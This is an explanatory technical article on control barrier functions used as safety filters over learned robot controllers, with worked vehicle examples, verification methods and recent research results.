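# Control barrier functions as safety filters for learned controllers

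## Writing the safety condition and building the filter

In control engineering, a control barrier function (CBF) assigns a number to every situation a machine can be in. The number is zero or above while the machine can still keep out of a stated danger, and negative once it cannot. A rule limits how fast the number may fall. Engineers mostly use the function inside a *safety filter*, a small module between a machine's main controller and its motors. The filter passes commands that respect the rule and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes such filters on four-legged robots, a kitchen robot arm, a semi-trailer truck and a racing drone at 100 km/h. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* documents a version for Simulink, a commercial package for designing controllers.

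The main controller can be almost anything, such as a program written by a specialist, a human pilot, or a neural network that learned by trial and error. The neural network is the hardest to verify, because nobody can check its output in every situation. A filter makes that check unnecessary, because the safety argument then rests on the filter and a model of the machine. How useful this is depends on what the argument assumes. The example of a vehicle driving towards a wall illustrates both the argument and its assumptions.

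### The vehicle, its model and two sets of states

The vehicle is d metres from the wall and approaches it at v metres per second. These two numbers are its *state*, written x = (d, v): they describe the system at one moment, well enough to predict what it does next under a given command. The command u is an acceleration, positive towards the wall. Braking can reach 2 m/s² and no more, so u is never below −2. The *dynamics model* says how the state changes (a prime marks a rate of change over time):

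d' = −v, v' = u

The general form is x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the state's rate of change when the command u is zero and g(x) is the effect of the command on that rate. Here f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). A *policy*, a learned rule that maps states to commands, drives the vehicle. It is the *nominal controller*, the one the safety filter supervises.

Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 0.5 m from the wall. The *constraint set* is then all states with d ≥ 0.5. A vehicle in this set may still be unable to avoid leaving it. For example, a vehicle 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s has 1 m left before the limit but needs v²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the similar example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

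The *safe set* excludes such doomed states. It contains only the states in the constraint set from which allowed commands can keep the system within the limit forever, and control theorists also call it a control invariant set. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The engineer must find a safe set and restrict the commands so that this set becomes forward invariant.

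### The condition on the command

Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. If h starts at or above zero and can never drop below it, the vehicle is safe for good. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out in 1942 when this happens for a system without commands: h must not be decreasing at any point on the edge of the set, where h = 0. (The edge has to be regular, in the sense that the gradient of h does not vanish there.) A control barrier function extends this demand from the edge to the whole set, in a milder form. The function h qualifies if in every state at least one allowed command u satisfies

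∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h(x) is how much h changes per unit change in each state variable, so the first term is h', the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. It is usually a constant times h, which makes the condition h' ≥ −αh, where α now denotes the constant.

The condition lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to its current value. With α = 1 per second and h = 2, h may fall by at most 2 per second. At h = 0.1 the limit is 0.1 per second, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. As a result, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking, because the state may approach the edge of the safe set, but not too quickly.

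The main theorem appears in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019). Any controller that meets the condition in every state keeps the safe set forward invariant, provided the controller is Lipschitz continuous, which prevents its commands from jumping as the state changes. Conversely, if a closed and bounded set has a regular boundary and some controller can keep the machine inside it, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some choice of α.

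The distance to spare, h = d − 0.5, does not work as a CBF for the vehicle because its rate of change, h' = −v, does not contain the command u. At any given distance and speed, the condition −v + α(d − 0.5) ≥ 0 therefore holds for every command or for none. With α = 1, at 6.5 m and 4 m/s it holds even for full throttle, while at 1.5 m and 4 m/s it fails even for full braking. More generally, *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) points out that distance to an obstacle defines a constraint set but is not a CBF unless the command acts directly on the rate at which position changes. Most motors and brakes produce forces, which change speed first and position only afterwards.

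The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/4

Now h is the room that would remain after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is h' = −v − (v/2)u, which does contain the command. Full braking, u = −2, gives h' = −v + v = 0, so an allowed command always meets the condition while h is non-negative. This makes h a valid CBF on the safe set for a vehicle moving towards the wall. At the edge of the set, however, full braking is the only command that meets the condition. Wabersich and colleagues write the definition with a strict inequality, so that some command always meets the condition with a margin. They need this to prove that the filter's output varies smoothly, but a designer could want it for simpler reasons, as the case of weak brakes below will show.

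Another repair keeps h = d − 0.5, differentiates it twice so that the command appears, and requires h'' + 2h' + h ≥ 0. The survey calls the result an exponential CBF. It works if the command has no limits, but can fail if it does. At 4.6 m and 4 m/s, it demands braking at 3.9 m/s², which the vehicle cannot deliver, although braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in time. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) warned of the same weakness in a similar construction of their own and called the design of barriers under command limits an open question. For this vehicle, school physics is enough to design such a barrier, but machines whose barriers nobody can write by hand need other methods.

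### The filter as a quadratic program

With a valid h in hand, the filter itself is short. At each moment it takes the nominal command u_nom and solves this problem:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a *quadratic program* because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. The constraint is linear because the command enters the dynamics model only as g(x) times u. It stays linear however complicated f, g and h are as functions of the state, because the state is a known set of numbers when the filter runs.

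With one constraint and no limits on the command, the solution takes one line of algebra. Write a for ∇h(x)·g(x), the effect of the command on h, and write s for the left side of the barrier condition at the nominal command, s = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u_nom) + α(h(x)). If s ≥ 0, the nominal command already meets the condition and the filter leaves it alone. If s < 0, the allowed commands lie on the far side of a flat boundary, and the nearest of them is at the foot of the perpendicular from u_nom:

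u = u_nom − s·aᵀ/‖a‖²

If the vehicle is at d = 6.5 m with v = 4 m/s and α = 1 per second, then h = 6.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 2. The policy outputs an acceleration of +1. Here a = −v/2 = −2 and s = −4 − 2 + 2 = −4, so the filter replaces the policy's acceleration with gentle braking, u = 1 − 2 = −1. Solving the condition directly for u gives the same limit, u ≤ 2αh/v − 2 = −1.

If the policy keeps outputting +1, the filter keeps overriding it. Braking rises to about 1.6 m/s² and then eases off, while the vehicle slowly approaches the half-metre line without crossing it.

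The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. In this state, the acceleration limit is α − 2 m/s². With α = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or harder, while with α = 3 it leaves the policy's +1 m/s² unchanged. A larger α delays intervention but makes the eventual braking harder. The safe set is the same whichever α is used, and so is the guarantee, as long as the model is right.

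Even at α = 1, the filter was stricter than necessary. The vehicle had a 2 m margin, and another tenth of a second of acceleration would have done no harm. The filter uses only the present rate of change, so it cannot account for whether the policy was about to brake anyway. Such interventions have side effects, including robots stalling short of their goal.

Real filters usually add the command limits, and often several barriers, as further linear constraints. A numerical solver then replaces the formula. Speed is rarely a problem. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers built on quadratic programs ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. They showed that their two driving examples always have a solution with the limits included, but they could not show that the resulting command changes without jumps, which the theorem requires.

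### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The analysis so far assumes the brakes can deliver a deceleration of 2 m/s². Suppose worn pads or a wet floor reduce the actual limit to 1.5 m/s², and nobody updates the model.

Suppose the vehicle starts at d = 4.5 m and v = 4 m/s. The filter computes h = 4.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 0, the edge of the safe set, and commands full braking, as the condition requires. In the model, h then stays at zero and the vehicle stops at the half-metre line. The real vehicle needs 4²/(2 × 1.5) = 5.33 m to stop but has only 4.5 m, so it crosses the half-metre line at 2 m/s and hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. The software has no bug and the theorem is still true, but the theorem assumes stronger brakes than the vehicle has.

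Under full braking, the model predicts h' = 0, while the real h starts falling at 1 m per second. A monitor comparing the two would detect the failure well before impact, but by then a warning would be of little use to this vehicle. According to the survey, a CBF condition that also holds outside the safe set drives the system back in after noise or model error has pushed it out, but this helps only if the machine has control effort to spare. Here, once h is negative, the condition requires braking harder than 2 m/s², which even the brakes in the model could not supply.

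The same fault can also stay hidden for a long time. From 6.5 m, with α = 1, the filter never commands much more than 1.5 m/s² of braking, and the worn brakes would still keep the vehicle outside the half-metre line, so repeated test runs from there would not reveal the fault. It appears when the vehicle reaches a state where the filter needs all the braking the model assumes is available, and a learned policy may take the vehicle to such a state.

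Some modelling errors are harmless because they err on the side of caution. *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) leaves air drag out of its car model. A barrier for the simplified car remains valid for the real one, since drag only adds to the braking. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the cautious choice is to assume braking weaker than the worst plausible performance. Assuming 1.5 m/s² gives h = d − 0.5 − v²/3, so the state at 4.5 m and 4 m/s has h = −1.33 and counts as unsafe. This assumption shrinks the safe set and makes the vehicle slow down earlier on every run, even when its brakes are perfect.

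Besides the assumption about the brakes, the guarantee requires accurate measurements of d and v, a start inside the safe set, and a filter that updates its command continuously. A real computer updates the command only in discrete steps.

### From barrier certificates to cruise control

The word "barrier" came to control theory from optimisation, where a barrier function is a penalty that grows steeply near a forbidden region. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie used *barrier certificates* to verify systems whose controller is already fixed. Prajna and Rantzer state in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* that if a certificate exists, no trajectory from the given starting states reaches the unsafe region. These certificates do not determine which command the controller should send.

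Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added the command to the condition in 2007 and introduced the name "control barrier function". According to the 2019 survey, their condition amounts to requiring a command that makes h' ≥ 0. For the vehicle at the wall, with h = d − 0.5 − v²/4, this means u ≤ −2 whenever the vehicle is moving, so it would have to brake at full force even with 100 m of clear floor ahead. Wabersich and colleagues add that the 2007 controller was unsuitable as a filter because it had a fixed structure that could not take an outside command.

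The version in use today comes from a 2014 conference paper by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. It relaxed the barrier condition away from the edge of the set and put the condition into a quadratic program. The task was to hold a chosen speed while staying "half the speedometer" behind the car in front, meaning that the gap in metres is half the speed in km/h. In simulation, the car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a slower car, with a target speed of 24 m/s. With a barrier for the gap alone, it kept its distance but exceeded the intended limit of 0.3 g on acceleration and braking. A second barrier, which subtracts the distance needed to slow down within that limit, fixed this, and the car braked earlier and kept a longer gap. The barrier for the wall is built the same way, with a stationary "car" in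 front and a fixed gap.

The 2014 barriers grew to infinity at the edge of the safe set, which is awkward for a vehicle's onboard computer. The follow-up work introduced the form h' ≥ −α(h), where h goes to zero at the edge. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied the effects of model error in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, and the journal paper by Ames, Xu and colleagues, published in print in August 2017, presented both forms together. Aaron Ames was at Texas A&M University at the time of the cruise-control paper, then moved to Georgia Tech and, in 2017, to Caltech, according to Robohub's *Aaron D. Ames*.

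### Two other kinds of filter

The two main alternatives to barrier functions are Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and predictive filters. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible safe set in advance by solving a differential equation over a grid of states, and its basic filter intervenes only at the edge of that set. A *predictive filter* searches at every step for a plan that begins with the nominal command and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. With the vehicle at 6.5 m and 4 m/s, both would let the policy's +1 through, because the vehicle could still stop afterwards, whereas the barrier filter with α = 1 turns it into −1. However, the computation for reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Predictive filters can handle larger systems but must solve a harder optimisation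 problem while the machine is running. Wabersich and colleagues tried all three on one simulated pendulum, with a nominal controller that pushed it towards its limits for six seconds. The reachability filter had a larger safe set than the barrier filter, after about a minute of computing on a laptop, but its commands still chattered somewhat at the edge, while the barrier filter's were smooth. A predictive filter looking 20 steps ahead changed the nominal commands least but needed several orders of magnitude more computation, and one looking only 2 steps ahead changed them most. The approaches can also be combined, because where the reachability solution is smooth enough, it is itself a valid CBF that a quadratic program can use directly. On a small onboard computer, the barrier filter is the easiest of the three to run because it needs the least computation, provided somebody has already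 found h.

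## Finding a valid barrier for a complex system

For the vehicle approaching the wall, the formula for stopping distance was enough to write h. Finding h is harder for an aircraft approaching a no-fly boundary. The constraint set is still easy to describe, because it involves only the distance to the boundary. But the room the aircraft needs to turn away depends on its speed, its bank and pitch angles, and how quickly it can roll. No simple formula describes the resulting safe set.

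A valid barrier is hard to find mostly because commands are limited. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, note that engineers can systematically construct a safe set when commands are unlimited, but that this becomes difficult under real limits. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability soon requires too much computation as state variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, it needs a million points for three variables and 10^16 for the eight in their aircraft model.

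*Sum-of-squares programming* is an older method that avoids the grid. It searches for h among polynomials and proves each condition by writing it as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the method generally also requires the dynamics to be polynomial, and that someone must carefully choose the polynomial's terms in advance.

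In most recent work, engineers accept a safe set smaller than the largest possible one. Some obtain it by simulating an escape manoeuvre while the machine runs. Others train a neural network to serve as the barrier function h and then try to prove that it is valid.

### Simulating an escape

A *backup controller* is a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or turning away, that brings the machine to a condition known to be safe. Let c(x) express the limit itself, which for the vehicle is d − 0.5. Let b(x) be non-negative on a small *backup set*, which the machine never leaves while the backup controller runs. For the vehicle, this set could be standing still beyond the half-metre line. The filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds from the present state and computes

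h(x) = min{ smallest value of c along the way, value of b at the end }

If h is non-negative, the simulated machine stays within the limit throughout and ends somewhere it can remain. The states where h is non-negative form a safe set, and the designer doesn't need to write a formula for it.

If the vehicle is 6.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, with full braking as the backup and T = 3 seconds, it stops after 2 seconds, 2.5 m from the wall. The smallest margin along the way is therefore 2 m, the same value that the stopping-distance formula gave. The designer has to scale b so that it is not the smaller of the two numbers. With T = 1 second, the simulation ends while the vehicle is still moving at 2 m/s, so the method rejects a safe state. It also rejects the state if the backup brakes at only 1 m/s², because the vehicle would then need 8 m to stop. A short simulation or a weak backup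 manoeuvre therefore makes the computed safe set smaller, but the states in it are still safe.

The method respects command limits because the backup controller only issues commands the machine can execute. It can also handle several limits at once by taking c to be the smallest of several margins, even though such a function has kinks that the usual theory does not allow. For their aircraft, Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction was shorter, as the backup.

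Putting this h into the quadratic program takes more work, because the program needs the gradient of h. The filter must then compute how the whole simulated path would shift if each state variable were slightly different now. Singletary and colleagues avoid the gradient by blending the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_nominal + λ·u_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

At the edge of the safe set, h = 0 and λ = 1, so the backup controller has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero. The constant β sets how quickly control shifts between the policy and the backup. At β = 2 and h = 0.5, the backup has a weight of 37%. If the policy then outputs +1 m/s² and the backup outputs −2 m/s², the vehicle brakes at 0.1 m/s². At h = 2, the backup's weight is under 2%, and the vehicle's acceleration is almost exactly the policy's output. The filter from the previous section, with α = 1, would already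 be braking at 1 m/s² there.

The blend keeps the safe set forward invariant because only the backup acts at the edge of the set. Its drawback is that λ depends only on the state, not on the nominal command. At h = 0.5, the blend replaces 37% of a policy's command even if the policy is already backing away from the wall, whereas a quadratic program would leave the command unchanged.

### Learning the escape

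Reinforcement learning can search for a better backup manoeuvre, which gives a larger safe set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) split the backup controller into two parts. Near a steady condition, such as driving straight along the middle of a lane, a simple linear controller keeps the machine inside a small region, which can be proved by conventional methods. Everywhere else, a neural network steers the machine towards that region. In training, the network receives a reward for reaching the region. The reward shrinks with every step taken, and the network receives nothing if the machine breaks the safety limit on the way.

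This network does not need to be verified, because the filter simulates the system under the network's control from the current state and counts that state as safe only if the simulated run reaches its target in time. Poor training therefore makes the safe set smaller but does not make it invalid. A second phase trains the policy that performs the task, with a quadratic program as its last layer, so that the policy learns with the filter already in place.

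They tested the method in simulation on two tasks where following the target path exactly would break the safety limit. A vehicle with three state variables had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre line. A drone with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop reaching 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. For each task, they trained ten policies with each method and ran every policy for 1,000 episodes. The policies trained with their method stayed within the limit in all 10,000 episodes of each task.

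The learned manoeuvre could also rescue the drone from 84% of task-relevant states, against 60% for a hand-designed one, and it reduced the typical position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. A policy trained only with a heavy penalty for violations stayed under the ceiling in 99.9% of episodes, but its error was nearly twice as large and it had no safety guarantee. For the three-variable vehicle, reachability analysis can still compute the exact safe set. In a separate test with a longer simulation horizon, the learned set covered 98.18% of that exact set on one cross-section, at a speed of 5 m/s. The paper reports no such comparison for the drone.

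A drone policy trained with the filter layer had no safe episodes when the layer was removed. A policy trained without the layer and filtered only afterwards was always safe, but it tracked the path 41–45% worse than the one trained with the layer. Training with the filter improves performance, but it can leave a policy that relies completely on the filter for safety.

The method is also fast enough to use. Although Yun and colleagues kept the gradient that the blended filter avoids, a decision for the drone took 0.62 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The proof needs a known, deterministic dynamics model or a differentiable simulator, and they have not tried the method on hardware. In their tests, the filter predicted with the same equations that moved the simulated machine, so the perfect score supports the proof and the code, but the tests could not have exposed a modelling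 error like the worn brakes.

### Training a network as the barrier

A *neural CBF* dispenses with the manoeuvre. Here the network itself is h: it takes the state and returns one number. Training pushes it towards three conditions, each with its own penalty, or loss term. Vertovec and colleagues build theirs from softplus(z), a smooth version of max(0, z), and a small margin δ:

- On unsafe states, h must be negative. The loss is softplus(h + δ).
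- On states labelled safe, h must be non-negative. The loss is softplus(δ − h).
- Wherever h is non-negative, some allowed command must satisfy the CBF condition. The loss is softplus(−(∇h·f + max over u of ∇h·g u + αh)).

The third term distinguishes a barrier from a classifier of safe and unsafe states. For example, the network might learn h = d − 0.5, which is not a valid CBF for the vehicle. At 1.5 m and 4 m/s, with α = 1, the bracket in the third term is −3 and the penalty is about 3, so training pushes the network to change the value of h at this state. The correct barrier is negative there, so the condition does not apply.

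The second term rules out a trivial solution, a network that returns −1 everywhere and meets the other two conditions because its safe set is empty. If the engineer labels every state within the limit as safe, the terms conflict, because some of those states lead unavoidably to a violation. Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states and only then phase in the third term, a procedure they call "somewhat heuristic".

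A neural network barrier does not require polynomial dynamics, and its safe set does not depend on one particular escape maneuver. Evaluating a small network and its gradient also takes little computation at run time. However, it is hard to verify that the trained network is a valid barrier.

### From samples to a proof

Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee that they hold in between. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. They trained a network of 36 neurons on 100,000 points for 200 rounds, then tested it on a denser set of points and found whole areas where the CBF condition failed. Another network, trained by an older method without verification, failed at only about 13 of a million test points, but the theorem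 allows no exceptions.

A first remedy is to search for states where the barrier fails. A program starts from many random states and follows the gradient towards states where the condition is closest to being violated. Any violation it finds is a *counterexample*, which shows that the barrier is invalid and can be added to the training data for the next round. If the search finds no violation, the barrier may still be invalid.

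Checking a finer grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. If every state in a unit cube must lie within 0.01 of a checked point in each coordinate, the grid needs 50 points per axis, or 2,500 points in 2 dimensions and about 4 × 10^13 in 8. At a million checks per second, the eight-dimensional grid would take more than a year. Even then, a proof would need a bound on how much the condition can change between neighbouring points.

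*Branch-and-bound verification* checks whole regions instead of points. The verifier computes a lower bound on the CBF condition over each region. If the bound is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and checks the smaller ones, because their bounds are tighter.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier obtains such bounds. It encloses every nonlinear step between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. For example, a common type of artificial neuron (a ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. For inputs y between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (y + 1)/2, which is a loose enclosure. For inputs between 0.5 and 1, the output is y, so the enclosure is exact. The allowed commands are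 easy to handle because the condition is linear in the command. The best command is therefore always at a corner of the allowed set, and the verifier only has to compare the corners.

In practice, the verifier first searches for counterexamples, then tries to bound the whole region at once, and only then splits it into smaller regions. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

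Wang and colleagues put such a verifier inside the training loop and fed the centres of unproved regions back as training data. Their pendulum network passed verification after 240 rounds of training, in about 20 minutes.

Vertovec and colleagues have since extended the bounds to larger networks with smooth activation functions. They compared their verifier with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, on identical networks. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons, their verifier took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. For a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their verifier took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The tests ran on an old consumer graphics card.

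The easiest of the six test systems needed 1,432 regions, while the hardest needed about 3 million and took 36 minutes, although both networks had two layers of 64 neurons. None of the six systems had more than four state variables. Branch-and-bound avoids dividing the space finely where the condition holds by a wide margin, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025), which uses dReal to verify functions that combine safety with stability, reports that verification takes longer when command limits are included.

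For a machine like the ten-variable drone, the backup method has a clear advantage because it checks only the path ahead from the current state, whereas a verifier has to cover every state in advance. Proving that a neural CBF is valid also doesn't establish how large its safe set is, since the network that returns −1 everywhere would pass immediately even though its safe set is empty.

### Language models that propose barriers

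A language model that was not trained for a specific machine can also propose barriers. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write barriers as explicit formulas for 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of these systems, the model also had to design the controller. The results are barrier certificates rather than CBFs, so they do not directly give a filter for an arbitrary policy.

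One agent retrieves a similar problem that the system has already solved, and a second proposes a formula. A third tests the formula on 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, sends it to solvers that attempt a formal proof. Failed formulas go back to the second agent with the violated conditions and counterexamples. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems from a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure. ChatGPT-4o solved 17 from a single prompt and 46 with the full procedure. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 came on the first attempt, with the help of retrieved examples. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what the approach can do now.

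The division of labour makes sense because a wrong guess only wastes time as long as the solver rejects it. Its weakness is that the third agent sometimes replaces functions such as the sine with polynomial approximations, and a proof about the approximation holds for the original system only if somebody bounds the error.

The published examples are also easier than their number of variables suggests. In one four-variable system, the controller could directly set the rate of change of every variable, with no limit on its commands, and the resulting barrier was just a sphere around the target. A 90% success rate on such problems does not show that language models can find barriers for much harder systems, such as an aircraft with eight state variables and two limited commands.

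### Barriers for what a camera sees

The methods so far require someone to write down the state and the limit. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody has a convenient list of numbers that describes the bag, or an equation for "about to spill". *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how it changes under each command. People label recorded images as spilled or not spilled. Reinforcement learning then estimates, for each latent state and command, how close the robot will come to a spill even if it acts as carefully as possible afterwards. This estimate serves as h. The filter samples thousands of commands, rejects those that let the estimate drop too fast, and picks the remaining command closest to the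 policy's choice.

A network trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same high value to every state without a spill, and the value then drops abruptly. A slightly risky command therefore scores about the same as a harmless one until it is too late. An added penalty made the value change gradually. Training only on data from a cautious policy also gave poor estimates for the commands that mattered, because that policy might never grasp the bag. The training data therefore included an equal amount from a policy that was trying to do the task. Without this mixture, the filter let the bag spill in 20% of trials of a scripted lift.

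They tested the filter with both changes on a real robot arm running a learned policy, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched to the cautious policy near danger prevented every spill but left the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so the success rate stayed at 38%. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. The remaining failures were all stalls from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike its training data.

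Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot formally guarantee this result because their method relies on learned components. Even with no spills in sixty trials, the true spill rate under the same conditions could plausibly be as high as about 5%. The method also depends on the danger being visible. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that the resulting policies can be unsafe when the latent state lacks the information that defines the hazard. For instance, if the camera images don't show how full a closed container is, a barrier computed from them cannot account for the contents.

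## Running the filter over a learned controller and testing it

Once an engineer has a valid barrier, they can run the filter during training, during operation, or both. The choice affects how freely the policy explores, how cautiously the machine moves, and which guarantees hold.

A filter that acts only in operation does not restrict the policy during training, so the policy can explore freely. This is harmless in a simulator but can wreck a real robot. Once the filter is running, the safety guarantee holds whatever the policy has learned. However, the system is overly cautious because the policy keeps producing commands that the filter rejects, and the corrections disrupt the policy's task. This is why the drone policy that was given its filter only after training tracked its path less accurately.

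Running the filter during training as well prevents crashes, and the policy learns to work within the limits. But it never experiences anything outside them, so it may miss efficient manoeuvres, and it may come to rely on the filter completely, as the other drone policy did. Removing the filter after training saves computation on the machine but gives up the guarantee.

### Removing the filter after training

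Ames's group at Caltech tried to train a policy that would stay safe without its filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filtered every command during training and added a barrier term to the reward:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here v is the velocity the policy proposes, v_safe is the filter's replacement, and σ sets how large a correction must be to count as serious. The first part is zero if the proposal meets the barrier condition and negative otherwise. The rest is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. The machine executes v_safe, and the policy is penalized for proposing an unsafe velocity.

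They tested the two ingredients separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. These are the success rates over 1,000 random environments:

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

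When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without any protection. It had not learned to stop proposing collisions, because the filter always prevented them. Most of the caution that remained without the filter seems to come from the reward. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is eight environments in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6% when random disturbances pushed the point off course. Policies trained with the filter also learned faster and avoided violations while learning.

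Yang and colleagues also proved a result about the discrete steps in which a simulator, like any computer, updates its commands. For a filtered point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, with time step Δt, the barrier value after k steps is at least

(1 − αΔt)^k · h(start) − ε

where the error ε shrinks to zero as the time step does. With α = 1 per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, h keeps at least 99% of its value at each step, apart from that error. The proof needs the filter, so it no longer applies once the filter is gone. What remains is a success rate, and 73 of the 1,000 runs without a filter failed.

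The same training method was then applied to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, which ran without a filter, partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make an explicit filter hard to run. One barrier measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another measured the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair. The robot changed its velocity to avoid obstacles when commanded to move straight toward them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. These results are demonstrations, without a success rate over repeated trials.

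### Filtering the commands a walking policy receives

Retraining a policy is impossible if it belongs to the manufacturer, and it is a slow way to add one new limit. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) leaves the G1's walking policy unchanged and filters the velocity commands it receives. The filter assumes that the robot moves at the commanded velocity plus a random error, which covers all of the policy's deviations from the command, so it does not need a model of the robot's 23 motorised joints.

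A generative network learns the distribution of this error from about six minutes of recorded walking. The distribution's average corrects the command, so that the robot tracks the intended velocity better, and its spread makes the barrier condition stricter. The condition now requires the expected value of h after the next step to be at least a fraction r of its current value. A higher r makes the condition more conservative.

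An average cannot rule out bad luck, so the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. It needs two assumptions. The variance of h at each step must stay below σ², and h must never come out more than δ below its expected value. Write m for r^K·h, the margin left if h shrinks as fast as the condition allows, and V for Kσ². Then the probability is at most

e^(m/δ) · (V/(mδ + V))^((mδ + V)/δ²)

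Suppose h starts at 5, with K = 10, σ = 0.2 and δ = 1. The limit on the risk is about 16% with r = 0.9 and about 1.4% with r = 0.95. In practice, the operator chooses an acceptable risk and the software computes r from it.

This guarantee is weak over a long walk, because the software recalculates r every K time steps and the risks add up. In the paper's simulation, each interval of ten time steps lasts a tenth of a second, so with a limit of 1% per interval, the total limit reaches 100% after ten seconds. The actual share of time steps in violation stayed well below the chosen risk, though. The guarantee also depends on values of σ and δ taken from recorded data and the robot's measured footsteps, and the proof covers only one obstacle at a time.

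On the real robot, Yang and colleagues tested both Unitree's built-in controller and one they had trained. With only a path planner, the robot touched obstacles because it did not follow the path exactly. With an ordinary barrier filter, which ignored the tracking error, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the learned error model, it got past the obstacle. Outdoors, it also avoided people while an operator steered it towards them with a joystick.

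### When the learned model is too poor

Six minutes of data were enough for SHIELD because its model was simple. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learned the whole dynamics model from data and ran the filter in both training and operation. A *Koopman model* adds numbers computed from the state to the state itself, so that the combined list changes almost linearly from one step to the next. The barrier condition then stays linear in the command, so the filter is still a quadratic program.

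To allow for the model's errors, they compared its predictions of h with 2,000 recorded steps it had not seen. The margin ρ is the size of error that 95% of those predictions stayed within. The filter then requires

predicted next h ≥ 0.1h + ρ

If no allowed command meets this, the program accepts a shortfall, called *slack*, at a heavy penalty. The guarantee lapses for that step.

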